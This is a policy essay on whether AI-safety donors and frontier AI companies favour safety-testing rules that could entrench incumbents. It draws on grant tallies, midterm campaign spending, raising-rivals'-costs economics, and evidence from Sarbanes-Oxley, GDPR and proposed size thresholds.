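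Public tallies of grants don't show whether the donors favor testing over other remedies, because they sort grants by cause. The clearest split available, for Open Philanthropy in 2024, covers only technical grants, so it would exclude any grant for research on liability law or competition policy. Tallinn's giving is no easier to sort. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round at $34.33 million, with 86 percent for AI safety, a category that would include both an evaluator and a campaign to pause AI development.

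This table sets out the comparison that critics need and how much of it the available tallies supply.

| Use of the money | Total in the public tallies | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and benchmarks | $19 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 | Covers technical grants only |
| Liability research | No separate total | Could sit within AI policy grants |
| Present-harms work | No separate total | Other foundations support much of it |
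| Competition policy | No separate total | Could sit within AI policy grants |
| Pause campaigns | No separate total | Counted as AI safety, like evaluations |

Donors may have funded a remedy even if no total is available for it. Estimating the missing totals would require reading each grant and deciding, for instance, how much of a think tank's general support went to work on liability.

The larger sums that reporters have traced suggest that the donors care more about which subject is studied than about which remedy is adopted. The Georgetown center received $97 million over three years, about five times what evaluations and benchmarks received in 2024, and RAND received another $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023. Levine said Open Philanthropy also funds AI policy groups that do not share its concerns about catastrophe. Critics still have good grounds for saying that its AI money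 has gone mostly to people worried about extreme risks, but much weaker grounds for saying that it has gone against liability. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, and its campaigning arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have combined safety duties with liability.

Research on AI's present harms has other funders. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which studies the industry's influence on regulation, lists the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative among its funders. A funder that leaves discrimination and privacy to others may be specializing rather than trying to keep those subjects off the agenda. But if one side's funders are much richer, lawmakers will hear more from that side, whatever anyone intended.

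Tallinn has published a list of measures he wants, and several of them would be expensive for an Anthropic shareholder. They include liability laws, certification of data centers, speed limits on AI development, committees that can veto it, and a global off-switch. He also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, an interview about his investments and fears, also covers the call for a moratorium.

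Liability and an off-switch would be strange choices if Tallinn chose remedies to protect his shares. Still, his list is weaker evidence than a record of grants would be. He has acknowledged that the list badly needs updating, and about half of his giving does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published grants. One critic told him that the more elaborate proposals might be a hidden gift to AI companies, which could go along with the procedures and undermine them later. The list also omits break-ups and merger bans, which would do the most to reduce the advantage of an incumbent he partly owns. However, someone mainly worried about extinction might leave them out because five smaller companies could build a dangerous system as easily as one large one.

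### What a donor stands to gain

A donor's financial interest in a rule is the sum, over every company in the portfolio, of the fraction owned times the change in that company's value:

gain = (s₁ × ΔV₁) + (s₂ × ΔV₂) + …

Here s is the fraction of a company that the donor owns, and ΔV is the change in the company's value caused by the rule.

Suppose a donor owns 0.1 percent of an incumbent worth $500 billion and 5 percent of each of ten $1 billion AI start-ups, so each half of the portfolio is worth $500 million. A testing rule would entrench the incumbent, raising its value by 4 percent and lowering the start-ups' value by 10 percent. A liability law would lower the incumbent's value by 6 percent and the start-ups' by 2 percent.

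| Rule | Change in incumbent stake | Change in start-up stakes | Donor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenching testing rule | +$20 million | −$50 million | −$30 million |
| Liability law | −$30 million | −$10 million | −$40 million |

This donor loses $30 million from entrenchment. With these percentages, a donor gains from the testing rule only if more than about 71 percent of the portfolio is in the incumbent. Critics who infer that an Anthropic investor wants the company entrenched therefore need to know what else the investor owns. A venture investor with dozens of small AI companies could easily lose money from the rule.

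The donor still has a reason to prefer testing to liability, because liability costs $10 million more. So the incentive behind the substitution version of the argument can remain even when the incentive behind the cost version is gone. The remaining incentive is small here because the portfolio is balanced. If the whole $1 billion were in the incumbent, the donor would gain $40 million from the testing rule and lose $60 million from the liability law, a difference of $100 million. These results also depend heavily on the assumed percentages. If lawsuits were likely to bankrupt start-ups, liability would cost an investor in start-ups more than the table shows.

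If a foundation holds the shares, the calculation is the same, but a $20 million gain becomes $20 million more in grants. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. That answers the accusation that he wants to get richer, but a donor who thinks the grants save lives may care more about them than about his own wealth. Tallinn has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He can give more when his holdings do well, and he believes his money is needed most if AI is advancing fast.

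A 4 percent rise in a $500 million stake would add $20 million, or about 2 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to give in 2026. The stake is probably worth more now, since Anthropic's valuation has climbed. But a foundation whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe would have to value its budget very highly to support a rule that it thought made the catastrophe more likely. The temptation is greater where the foundation thinks two remedies would work about equally well, and selling the shares would remove it.

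### What other AI investors pay for

Several of the richest AI investors paid to fight regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. If stakes in AI companies made people favor testing, we would expect these investors to fund it too.

Two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, did most of the AI industry's campaigning. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes one, Leading the Future, as favoring light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its backers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

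| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit |
| Aim | Light rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

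Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Stan's earlier article *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) says Leading the Future's side wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

The published totals measure different things. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge counts $50.7 million of that in the primaries. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Not all of that went to elections, since Anthropic barred the nonprofit that received its gift from spending it on them.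 White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, gives a total of $250 million, but that includes money from the cryptocurrency industry. She found that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI investors as a class favor safety testing because it protects them. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm with large AI holdings, and Brockman helps run OpenAI. All three had strong financial reasons to want OpenAI entrenched, yet they paid for a campaign against the kind of state law that critics say would entrench it. Donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn are unusual among AI investors because of their beliefs about the danger.

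Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic's interests differ from OpenAI's. Anthropic markets itself as cautious, so rules that demand caution might suit it better than its competitors. An investor who opposes all regulation might also prefer a testing rule to breaking up AI firms if some regulation were inevitable. The campaign money is good evidence that AI investors don't all share the same interest, but only modest evidence of what compromise any one of them would accept.

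News coverage of the companies' influence shows a similar pattern. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down harms, and found 249 instances. The most common argument that companies and governments used to justify this influence was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape came next, with 15. Arguments for self-regulation, the closest of the study's categories to a case for voluntary frameworks, were among the less common.

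On this evidence, the industry's usual request is for fewer rules, which fits corrosive capture better than a scheme to promote demanding tests. But the numbers need care, because researchers had picked 25 of the 100 articles from a collection about capture. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage of AI summits and European negotiations between late 2023 and early 2025. The innovation argument appeared in 24 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. The study also looked at companies and governments, not charitable donors, so it does not show how often investor-donors promote testing. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the tactics they counted changed any law.

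### Sincere warnings and biased remedies

The dispute over money reflects a deeper one over whether the people who warn of catastrophe mean it. That dispute intensified in September 2026, after an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, accused corporations of orchestrating a panic to invite rules that protect existing power. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as AI in weapons. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI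 replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest defense, in three arguments. Alexander first argues that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites people who gave up money to speak, including Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

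His second argument is about dates. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. A similar point holds for Tallinn. Months before he invested in Anthropic, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) described him as perhaps the technology investor who had done most about the threat. The point is weaker in his case because he had been an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

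The third argument, that such a plot would be stupid, has some support from recent events. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that global markets dipped on the Monday after four leading AI companies endorsed a possible pause, and President Trump called the talk of danger a hoax. But investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion that same month, so the warnings had not obviously hurt it. An initial market dip also doesn't rule out a long-run benefit to a company. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown the leading companies negotiated among themselves could preserve their lead.

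Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell products or shut out rivals. It is much less useful for choosing between remedies. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent has not said whether testing, liability or breaking up the companies would reduce it most. Amodei's views in 2013 do not show why he prefers particular rules now. Some of the people Alexander cites as independent also have ties to the companies. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023, and Paul Christiano, whom Alexander cites for leaving OpenAI, now sits on the board of its foundation.

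Several skeptics accept that the warnings are sincere but object anyway. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that the insiders believe what they say, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them. Gavin Baker, himself a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere about his proposals, which "would be good for his business over the long-term." Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders have been promoting the accusation that AI safety is a bought-and-paid-for campaign, but concedes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism. Almost everyone in this dispute has a financial interest, so that alone is not enough to dismiss an argument.

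A donor who sincerely finds testing promising may still look harder for the flaws in liability if liability would cost him money, and may never notice his bias. The selection of grantees can have the same effect even if the grantees are unbiased. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges, donors often choose people who already agree with them, and the money then gives those people more influence. A researcher at RAND or METR could reach every conclusion independently and still owe the job to a donor who liked the direction of the work.

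Only cases in which a donor's beliefs conflict with his financial interests can show which of the two guides his giving. Tallinn's support for liability laws is one such case, and it counts in his favor. Critics have not produced an opposite case, in which a donor thought liability would make AI safer but rejected a grant for it because it might lower the value of his shares.

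## How a testing requirement could burden rivals more than incumbents

The cost version of the argument is that testing rules entrench incumbents because smaller rivals find them harder to afford. Economists call a firm's strategy "raising rivals' costs" when it welcomes a burden on its whole industry because the burden will hurt its competitors more.

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. Dickinson (2026) cites three of Metcalf's reasons for this in *Law Proofing the Future*: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Dickinson adds that regulators who lack expertise will ask the dominant companies for it.

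These are good reasons to expect AI companies to have influence, but they don't show how the companies would use it. An industry that knows more than its regulator can just as easily persuade it to do very little. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which moral campaigners for a ban on alcohol sales help the smugglers who profit from the ban. The theory also requires a group that profits, so the argument about testing costs holds only if incumbents would gain more from the requirement than they spend on their own tests.

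### How a rule could favor large firms

The most obvious way a testing requirement could burden rivals more than incumbents is by imposing a fixed compliance cost. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and secure facilities, and the cost depends on how hard the question is, not on how many customers the model has. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a regulator that would approve frontier models before release, acknowledges that smaller firms may be unable to afford an expensive approval process.

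Suppose a testing rule delays every new model by two months. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model, but a start-up launching its first model has nothing to sell. If the start-up has enough cash for a year, it uses a sixth of it waiting. The incumbent may still lose more money in total because it has more sales at stake, and a company slightly behind it gets two months to catch up. Delay is therefore hardest on first-time entrants and may help the market leader's established rivals.

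A shortage of evaluators could turn a short delay into a long one. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that covered developers engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, but concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist." If developers need more evaluations than the evaluators can carry out, some will have to wait, probably those that don't already work with an evaluator. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. That would stop incumbents from getting priority but would not relieve the shortage.

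A rule can also favor incumbents by requiring what they already do. Dickinson warns that large technology companies promote their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or differently designed systems will struggle to comply. Anthropic's proposal would require a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already publishes all three, whereas a newcomer would have to start producing them. Still, regulators usually begin with methods that someone has already tried, and a newcomer can copy a published template with less work than Anthropic would need to invent one. The similarity between the proposal and Anthropic's own practices would be more suspicious if the rule required a method that only one company used and that did little for safety.

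Open-weight developers could not meet some requirements however much they spent. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. They can test a model before release like any other developer, but afterwards they cannot withdraw it, watch for misuse or stop users from removing its safeguards. Anthropic's proposal includes the option of letting an agency, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. An open-weight developer could not comply with such a restriction, while a company that runs its model on its own servers could do so within hours.

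Evaluation before release is also harder to pass for a developer that releases open weights, because safeguards that users can remove should count for little. The developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, but the model might lose useful knowledge. This disadvantage has little to do with size, since Meta and Alibaba have both released open weights and could afford almost any test. Stricter treatment may also be justified if a model can help cause a disaster, because nobody can recall it after release.

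### When an incumbent gains from its own burden

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm profits from a cost that it also has to pay. They imagined a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When costs go up, the small firms produce less, the price rises, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. It gains if, at its original level of output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

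Δp > ΔAC

Here p is the price, AC is the dominant firm's average cost, and Δ means "the change in". The firm may do better still by adjusting its output.

How far the price rises depends on the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. In the model, with the dominant firm's output held fixed, the price rise works out as

Δp = ΔMC × 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how sharply customers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how sharply the small firms expand when it does. Take a dominant firm with 60 percent of the market, and let ε be 1 and εₛ be 2. The fraction is then 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by 44 cents, so the dominant firm gains if its own average cost goes up by less than 44 cents.

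Salop and Scheffman cite *Pennington*, an American antitrust case. By one economist's analysis, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small firms that relied on labor than for dominant firms that relied on machinery. They point out that raising rivals' costs is less risky than a price war, because a dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first and can benefit even if no competitor leaves the market.

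That last advantage mostly disappears when the burden is a test. A company that tests a model once, before release, pays a fixed cost, which adds nothing to the cost of answering another question. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, a later paper, notes that Salop and Scheffman's argument concerned variable costs. In their model, a fixed cost affects the price only if it makes some firms close or keeps others from starting. By contrast, a requirement to run a safety filter on every answer would raise marginal cost, and could raise prices even if every competitor stayed in business. The safeguards that follow a bad test result may therefore matter more for competition than the test itself.

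Higher costs usually leave customers worse off, but Salop and Scheffman allow that customers may benefit even at a higher price if a rule makes people want the product more. Testing could increase demand in this way if businesses were avoiding AI because they did not trust it.

### One testing cost and three firms

Suppose complying with a testing rule costs any developer $20 million a year. That figure and the revenues in the table are invented for illustration. In the last column, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt.

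| Firm | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $30 billion | 0.07 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Challenger | $600 million | 3.3 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Start-up | $50 million | 40 percent | 0 |

Without the exemption, the start-up would probably close or never train a model that the rule covered. But the incumbent would gain little from that. If half of the start-up's customers moved to the incumbent, its sales would rise by $25 million. At a 40 percent margin, that is $10 million, half of what the incumbent spends on compliance. The incumbent would gain overall only if prices also rose or if the start-up would otherwise have become a serious rival.

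The incumbent would gain much more if the challenger closed. If half of the challenger's customers then moved to the incumbent, they would bring it $300 million in sales and $120 million in margin. However, a $20 million cost, or 3.3 percent of the challenger's revenue, seldom closes a company on its own. It also looks small beside the cost of staying at the frontier, since it is 2 percent of the billion-dollar training run that an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had in mind.

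The exemption helps the start-up but not the challenger, whose burden is still 50 times the incumbent's as a share of revenue. It also makes a company's profit fall when its revenue crosses the $500 million threshold. With a 10 percent profit margin before testing costs, a company earns about $50 million just below the threshold and $30 million just above it. It would need about $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. A slow-growing company might therefore decide to stay below the threshold. A company that doubles its revenue every year would reach $700 million about six months after crossing the threshold, so it would be unlikely to plan its growth around the rule.

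These results depend on compliance costing $20 million. If it cost $219,000, a figure from financial auditing, even the start-up would pay only 0.4 percent of its revenue. A serious biological or cyber evaluation probably costs more than that, and a law like the one Anthropic proposes would also require regular reports and a security program.

### Evidence from financial audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, is one of the closest parallels to an AI testing requirement. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its financial controls each year and an outside auditor to check their assessment. Third-party review of an AI developer's safety claims would work much the same way. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have exempted many smaller and newer companies from the auditor's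 check.

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the median increase in audit fees was $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year companies lost the exemption. Fees then leveled off. GAO used total audit fees because companies do not report the cost of the outside check separately, and its sample of 98 companies does not represent all listed companies. The cost may be much higher for some firms. One exempt biotechnology company expected its audit fees to double to $1 million and its internal costs to rise by $400,000.

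Compliance costs rise much more slowly than company revenue. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti in which companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year on internal compliance, while companies above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. In the law's early years, the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion, according to a GAO report that Fox News covered at the time.

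It is less clear that these costs kept small companies from growing. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) looked for companies crowding just below the size at which a rule would start to apply to them. They found significant crowding at several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012, and used it to estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value. The rules discouraged private companies from listing more than they drove listed ones away, as a barrier to entry would. But the rules explained only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies, which has fallen by about half since the 1990s, according to Columbia Business School.

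*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found a weaker reaction to Sarbanes-Oxley itself. It compared the number of companies just below $75 million in publicly held shares, where the outside check began, with the number that a smooth distribution would predict. There was no crowding below the threshold before the law and a modest amount from 2003 to 2009. The crowding almost vanished from 2010 to 2015, even though Congress gave companies more reason to stay below the threshold by making their exemption permanent in 2010. Regulators had simplified the audit standard in 2007, which may help explain the decline. Staying below a threshold also has costs, so a lack of crowding does not prove that compliance was cheap.

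Like the costs of financial audits, the costs of AI testing would probably jump when the rule first applies and then grow more slowly than revenue. The amounts would not be comparable, because financial auditors are plentiful and work to settled standards, while AI evaluators are few and still developing their methods. A first-time developer could therefore face a longer wait and a less predictable bill than a newly listed company does.

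Exemptions also have drawbacks for the companies that receive them. GAO reviewed 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Of the exempt companies, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the non-exempt companies. Several studies GAO reviewed found that newly listed companies paid more for capital when they disclosed less. An AI start-up that skips testing could similarly lose cautious business customers to a rival that has completed it.

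### Evidence from data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the law took effect, the websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained the most.

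This happened because of choices the suppliers' customers made. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer a large supplier because it offers a better product or lower legal risk. A bank might prefer a large AI developer for the same reasons, so a testing rule could push customers toward incumbents even if every developer could afford the tests.

But by the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. Only advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely, remained more concentrated, by 6.3 percent. Most of the big suppliers' advantage lasted only about seven months. Regulators issued few fines that year, so websites may have stopped worrying about them. The lasting effect among advertising suppliers suggests that strict enforcement might have made the overall effect last longer.

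*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much greater damage among phone apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of entry by new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as steeply, so many of the missing apps would have been popular. The paper's model implies that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 percent, without counting any gain in privacy. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

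This is strong evidence that a broad rule can discourage small developers, but much weaker evidence about frontier AI. The GDPR raised apps' costs and also reduced what they could earn from advertising, whereas a safety test would not reduce an AI company's revenue in that way. Apps are cheap to make, so a modest legal bill can decide whether one is worth launching. Because the law affected companies worldwide, the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. A drop in the number of apps also doesn't necessarily mean that large developers gained.

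### Thresholds that leave small firms out

The main reply to the cost argument is that frontier testing rules, unlike the GDPR, apply only to a few very large developers. *Certified Safe* says that its proposed rule for the largest projects of the largest firms would affect few small firms, though it might affect more new entrants. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue more generally that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

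Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table compares these thresholds with the main ones in three laws, including New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| Rule | Computing used in training | Financial condition |
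|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in total revenue for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in total revenue |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, with some exceptions | None |

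The start-up in the example would escape the main duties in California and New York and all of those in Anthropic's proposal, but it might not escape the EU's. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 percent efficiency and rents for $2 an hour would take about seven million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of about $14 million. This rough estimate leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, but a well-funded start-up could spend $14 million. By the same calculation, reaching 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million.

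The EU's rules also require testing more directly than the others in the table. Developers of covered models must evaluate them and try to provoke harmful behavior, whereas California's law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose their assessments. Yet the EU's rules do the least to exempt small firms, though they reduce the burden on them a little by calling for simpler ways to comply.

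The financial condition will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier models would use ten times as much computing as a fixed threshold about 18 months after reaching it, and companies well behind the leaders would begin to cross it too. A revenue or spending condition would still exempt those companies until they are large. Anthropic's research spending condition also covers a developer that has raised billions but sells nothing, though a company spending $1 billion a year on research could afford the $20 million in the example.

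### How far the reply holds

Legislators can change a threshold after companies and voters have accepted the law. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The European Commission can already amend its computing threshold and designate models that fall below it. New York's legislature originally passed a RAISE Act that covered companies spending more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, then replaced that condition with the revenue condition before the law took effect.

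In financial auditing, though, the exemptions have mostly grown. Congress widened them in 2010 and 2012, and the SEC widened them again in 2020. In May 2026, the SEC proposed to keep the outside check only for its top class of companies and to raise the threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). Small companies complained about the costs for years and large business groups supported them, so AI start-ups could find similar allies.

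The same proposal would exempt companies from the outside check for five years after listing. One consultant quoted by Ho expected OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit, because both were preparing to list. An exemption for "new" companies can therefore help some of the largest in the world if newness is measured from the listing date. A revenue threshold would avoid this problem.

A capability-based trigger would be harder to reconcile with the reply. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make more sense than a training-cost threshold. It does not say whether the financial condition would remain. Without that condition, the law could cover a start-up because of what its model could do, and the start-up would have to pay for some testing just to find out whether it was covered. Keeping the condition would let a small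 company legally release an untested model as dangerous as one that Google had to test.

The case for exempting small firms is therefore strongest while dangerous capabilities are expensive to develop. If a $14 million training run could produce a model that helped people make biological weapons, lawmakers would have a good reason to lower the testing threshold, even though this would burden small developers. The argument that testing costs hurt rivals more than incumbents would then be partly right, but that would not show that incumbents had captured the law.

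A growing company would still face a sudden rise in costs when it crossed any of these thresholds. *Certified Safe* suggests charging developers fees and using some of the money to subsidize small firms and new entrants, which would also get more help from the regulator. A subsidy that shrank gradually as revenue grew would smooth out the rise in costs. The subsidy would not help open-weight developers comply with rules about models already in use, because they cannot recall a model after releasing its weights.

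## How voluntary frameworks could take the place of binding rules

When lawmakers see companies testing their own models under voluntary frameworks, they may delay legislation or pass a law that only requires what the companies already do. The substitution version of the argument holds only if a stricter rule was achievable and the frameworks made it less likely.

### Rigorous enough to trust, too new to legislate

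Voluntary frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to adopt matching safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out four such levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Each company sets its own capability levels and safeguards and can later revise them.

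In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies defend their voluntary commitments with two claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that their evaluations are rigorous. Anthropic has written that its tests provide "strong evidence" of a model's skill, and OpenAI has called its own "science-backed". The second, made when governments ask about regulation, is that the science is "nascent", as OpenAI said in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024. The first claim gives the public a reason to trust the voluntary commitments, and the second gives governments a reason to fund research and hold off on detailed laws. That research then makes the evaluations look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for leaving the commitments voluntary.

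Yew and Judge see a precedent in the "ethical AI" of the late 2010s. When a series of scandals in 2018 led to talk of regulation, technology companies turned the discussion toward voluntary principles and technical fixes that would leave their products on sale, such as less biased facial recognition for the police.

A company can, however, reasonably rely on a test that it can revise next month and still doubt whether the test belongs in a statute. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says Anthropic learned this from its own policy. He thinks a company that gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements will very likely spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. But this defense works only until the testing methods settle. A company that still called the science too young after that would be doing what Yew and Judge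 describe.

There are also good reasons to doubt the claim of rigor. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations set only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that they cannot reliably forecast the abilities of future models or robustly assess the risks from AI that acts on its own. It concludes that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way of making AI safe. These limits are as much a problem for binding tests as for voluntary commitments, because making a test compulsory doesn't make it detect more.

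Yew and Judge study how companies use evaluations in arguments about law, and they say explicitly that they are not calling evaluations useless. Their evidence, mostly company statements, shows that companies made both claims, but not that a legislator dropped a bill because of them. It also reveals little about donors. The closest link is Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, formerly of Open Philanthropy, whose 2024 essay Yew and Judge cite for the idea of if-then commitments.

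One of Yew and Judge's main quotations also reads differently in context. They quote Amodei's remark that the youth of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" as an example of a company arguing for lighter regulation. The remark comes from Anthropic's (2024) August letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about SB 1047, where it appears in a list of the bill's benefits. Amodei added that a young field is also a reason to push companies to invest in safety science, which he thought the bill would do. A letter from July would have supported Yew and Judge much better, because in it Anthropic (2024) called AI safety "a nascent field" to argue that the state should not enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred.

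### The case against evaluation regimes

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by Gabriel Alfour, makes a harsher case. Alfour wants much stricter rules. He co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and, according to ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour*, helped found ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. He advises ControlAI and recommends it in the post as a better use of funders' money. He discloses the connection, but he is competing with evaluators for some of the same donations.

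Alfour first objects that evaluations matter only if a law requires action on the results. Apollo Research had published the assumptions behind its work, including that regulations would require external audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour answers that "There is no such regulation" and that evaluators have drawn effort away from getting one.

A commenter replied that regulations do exist, naming the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's framework law. The commenter added that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed, but gave no evidence for this beyond personal understanding. The laws themselves are easier to check against Apollo's assumptions. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model, but California's law mainly holds companies to frameworks they write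 themselves. Alfour therefore overstated the point, although he was close to right about the United States when he wrote.

Another reply was that laws need working tests to refer to. If evaluators already exist, a legislature only has to make companies work with them, which is easier than inventing an enforcement system. Creating an agency with broad powers and letting it develop the tests later takes more political will, and the agency might spend years on procedure before it stopped anything dangerous.

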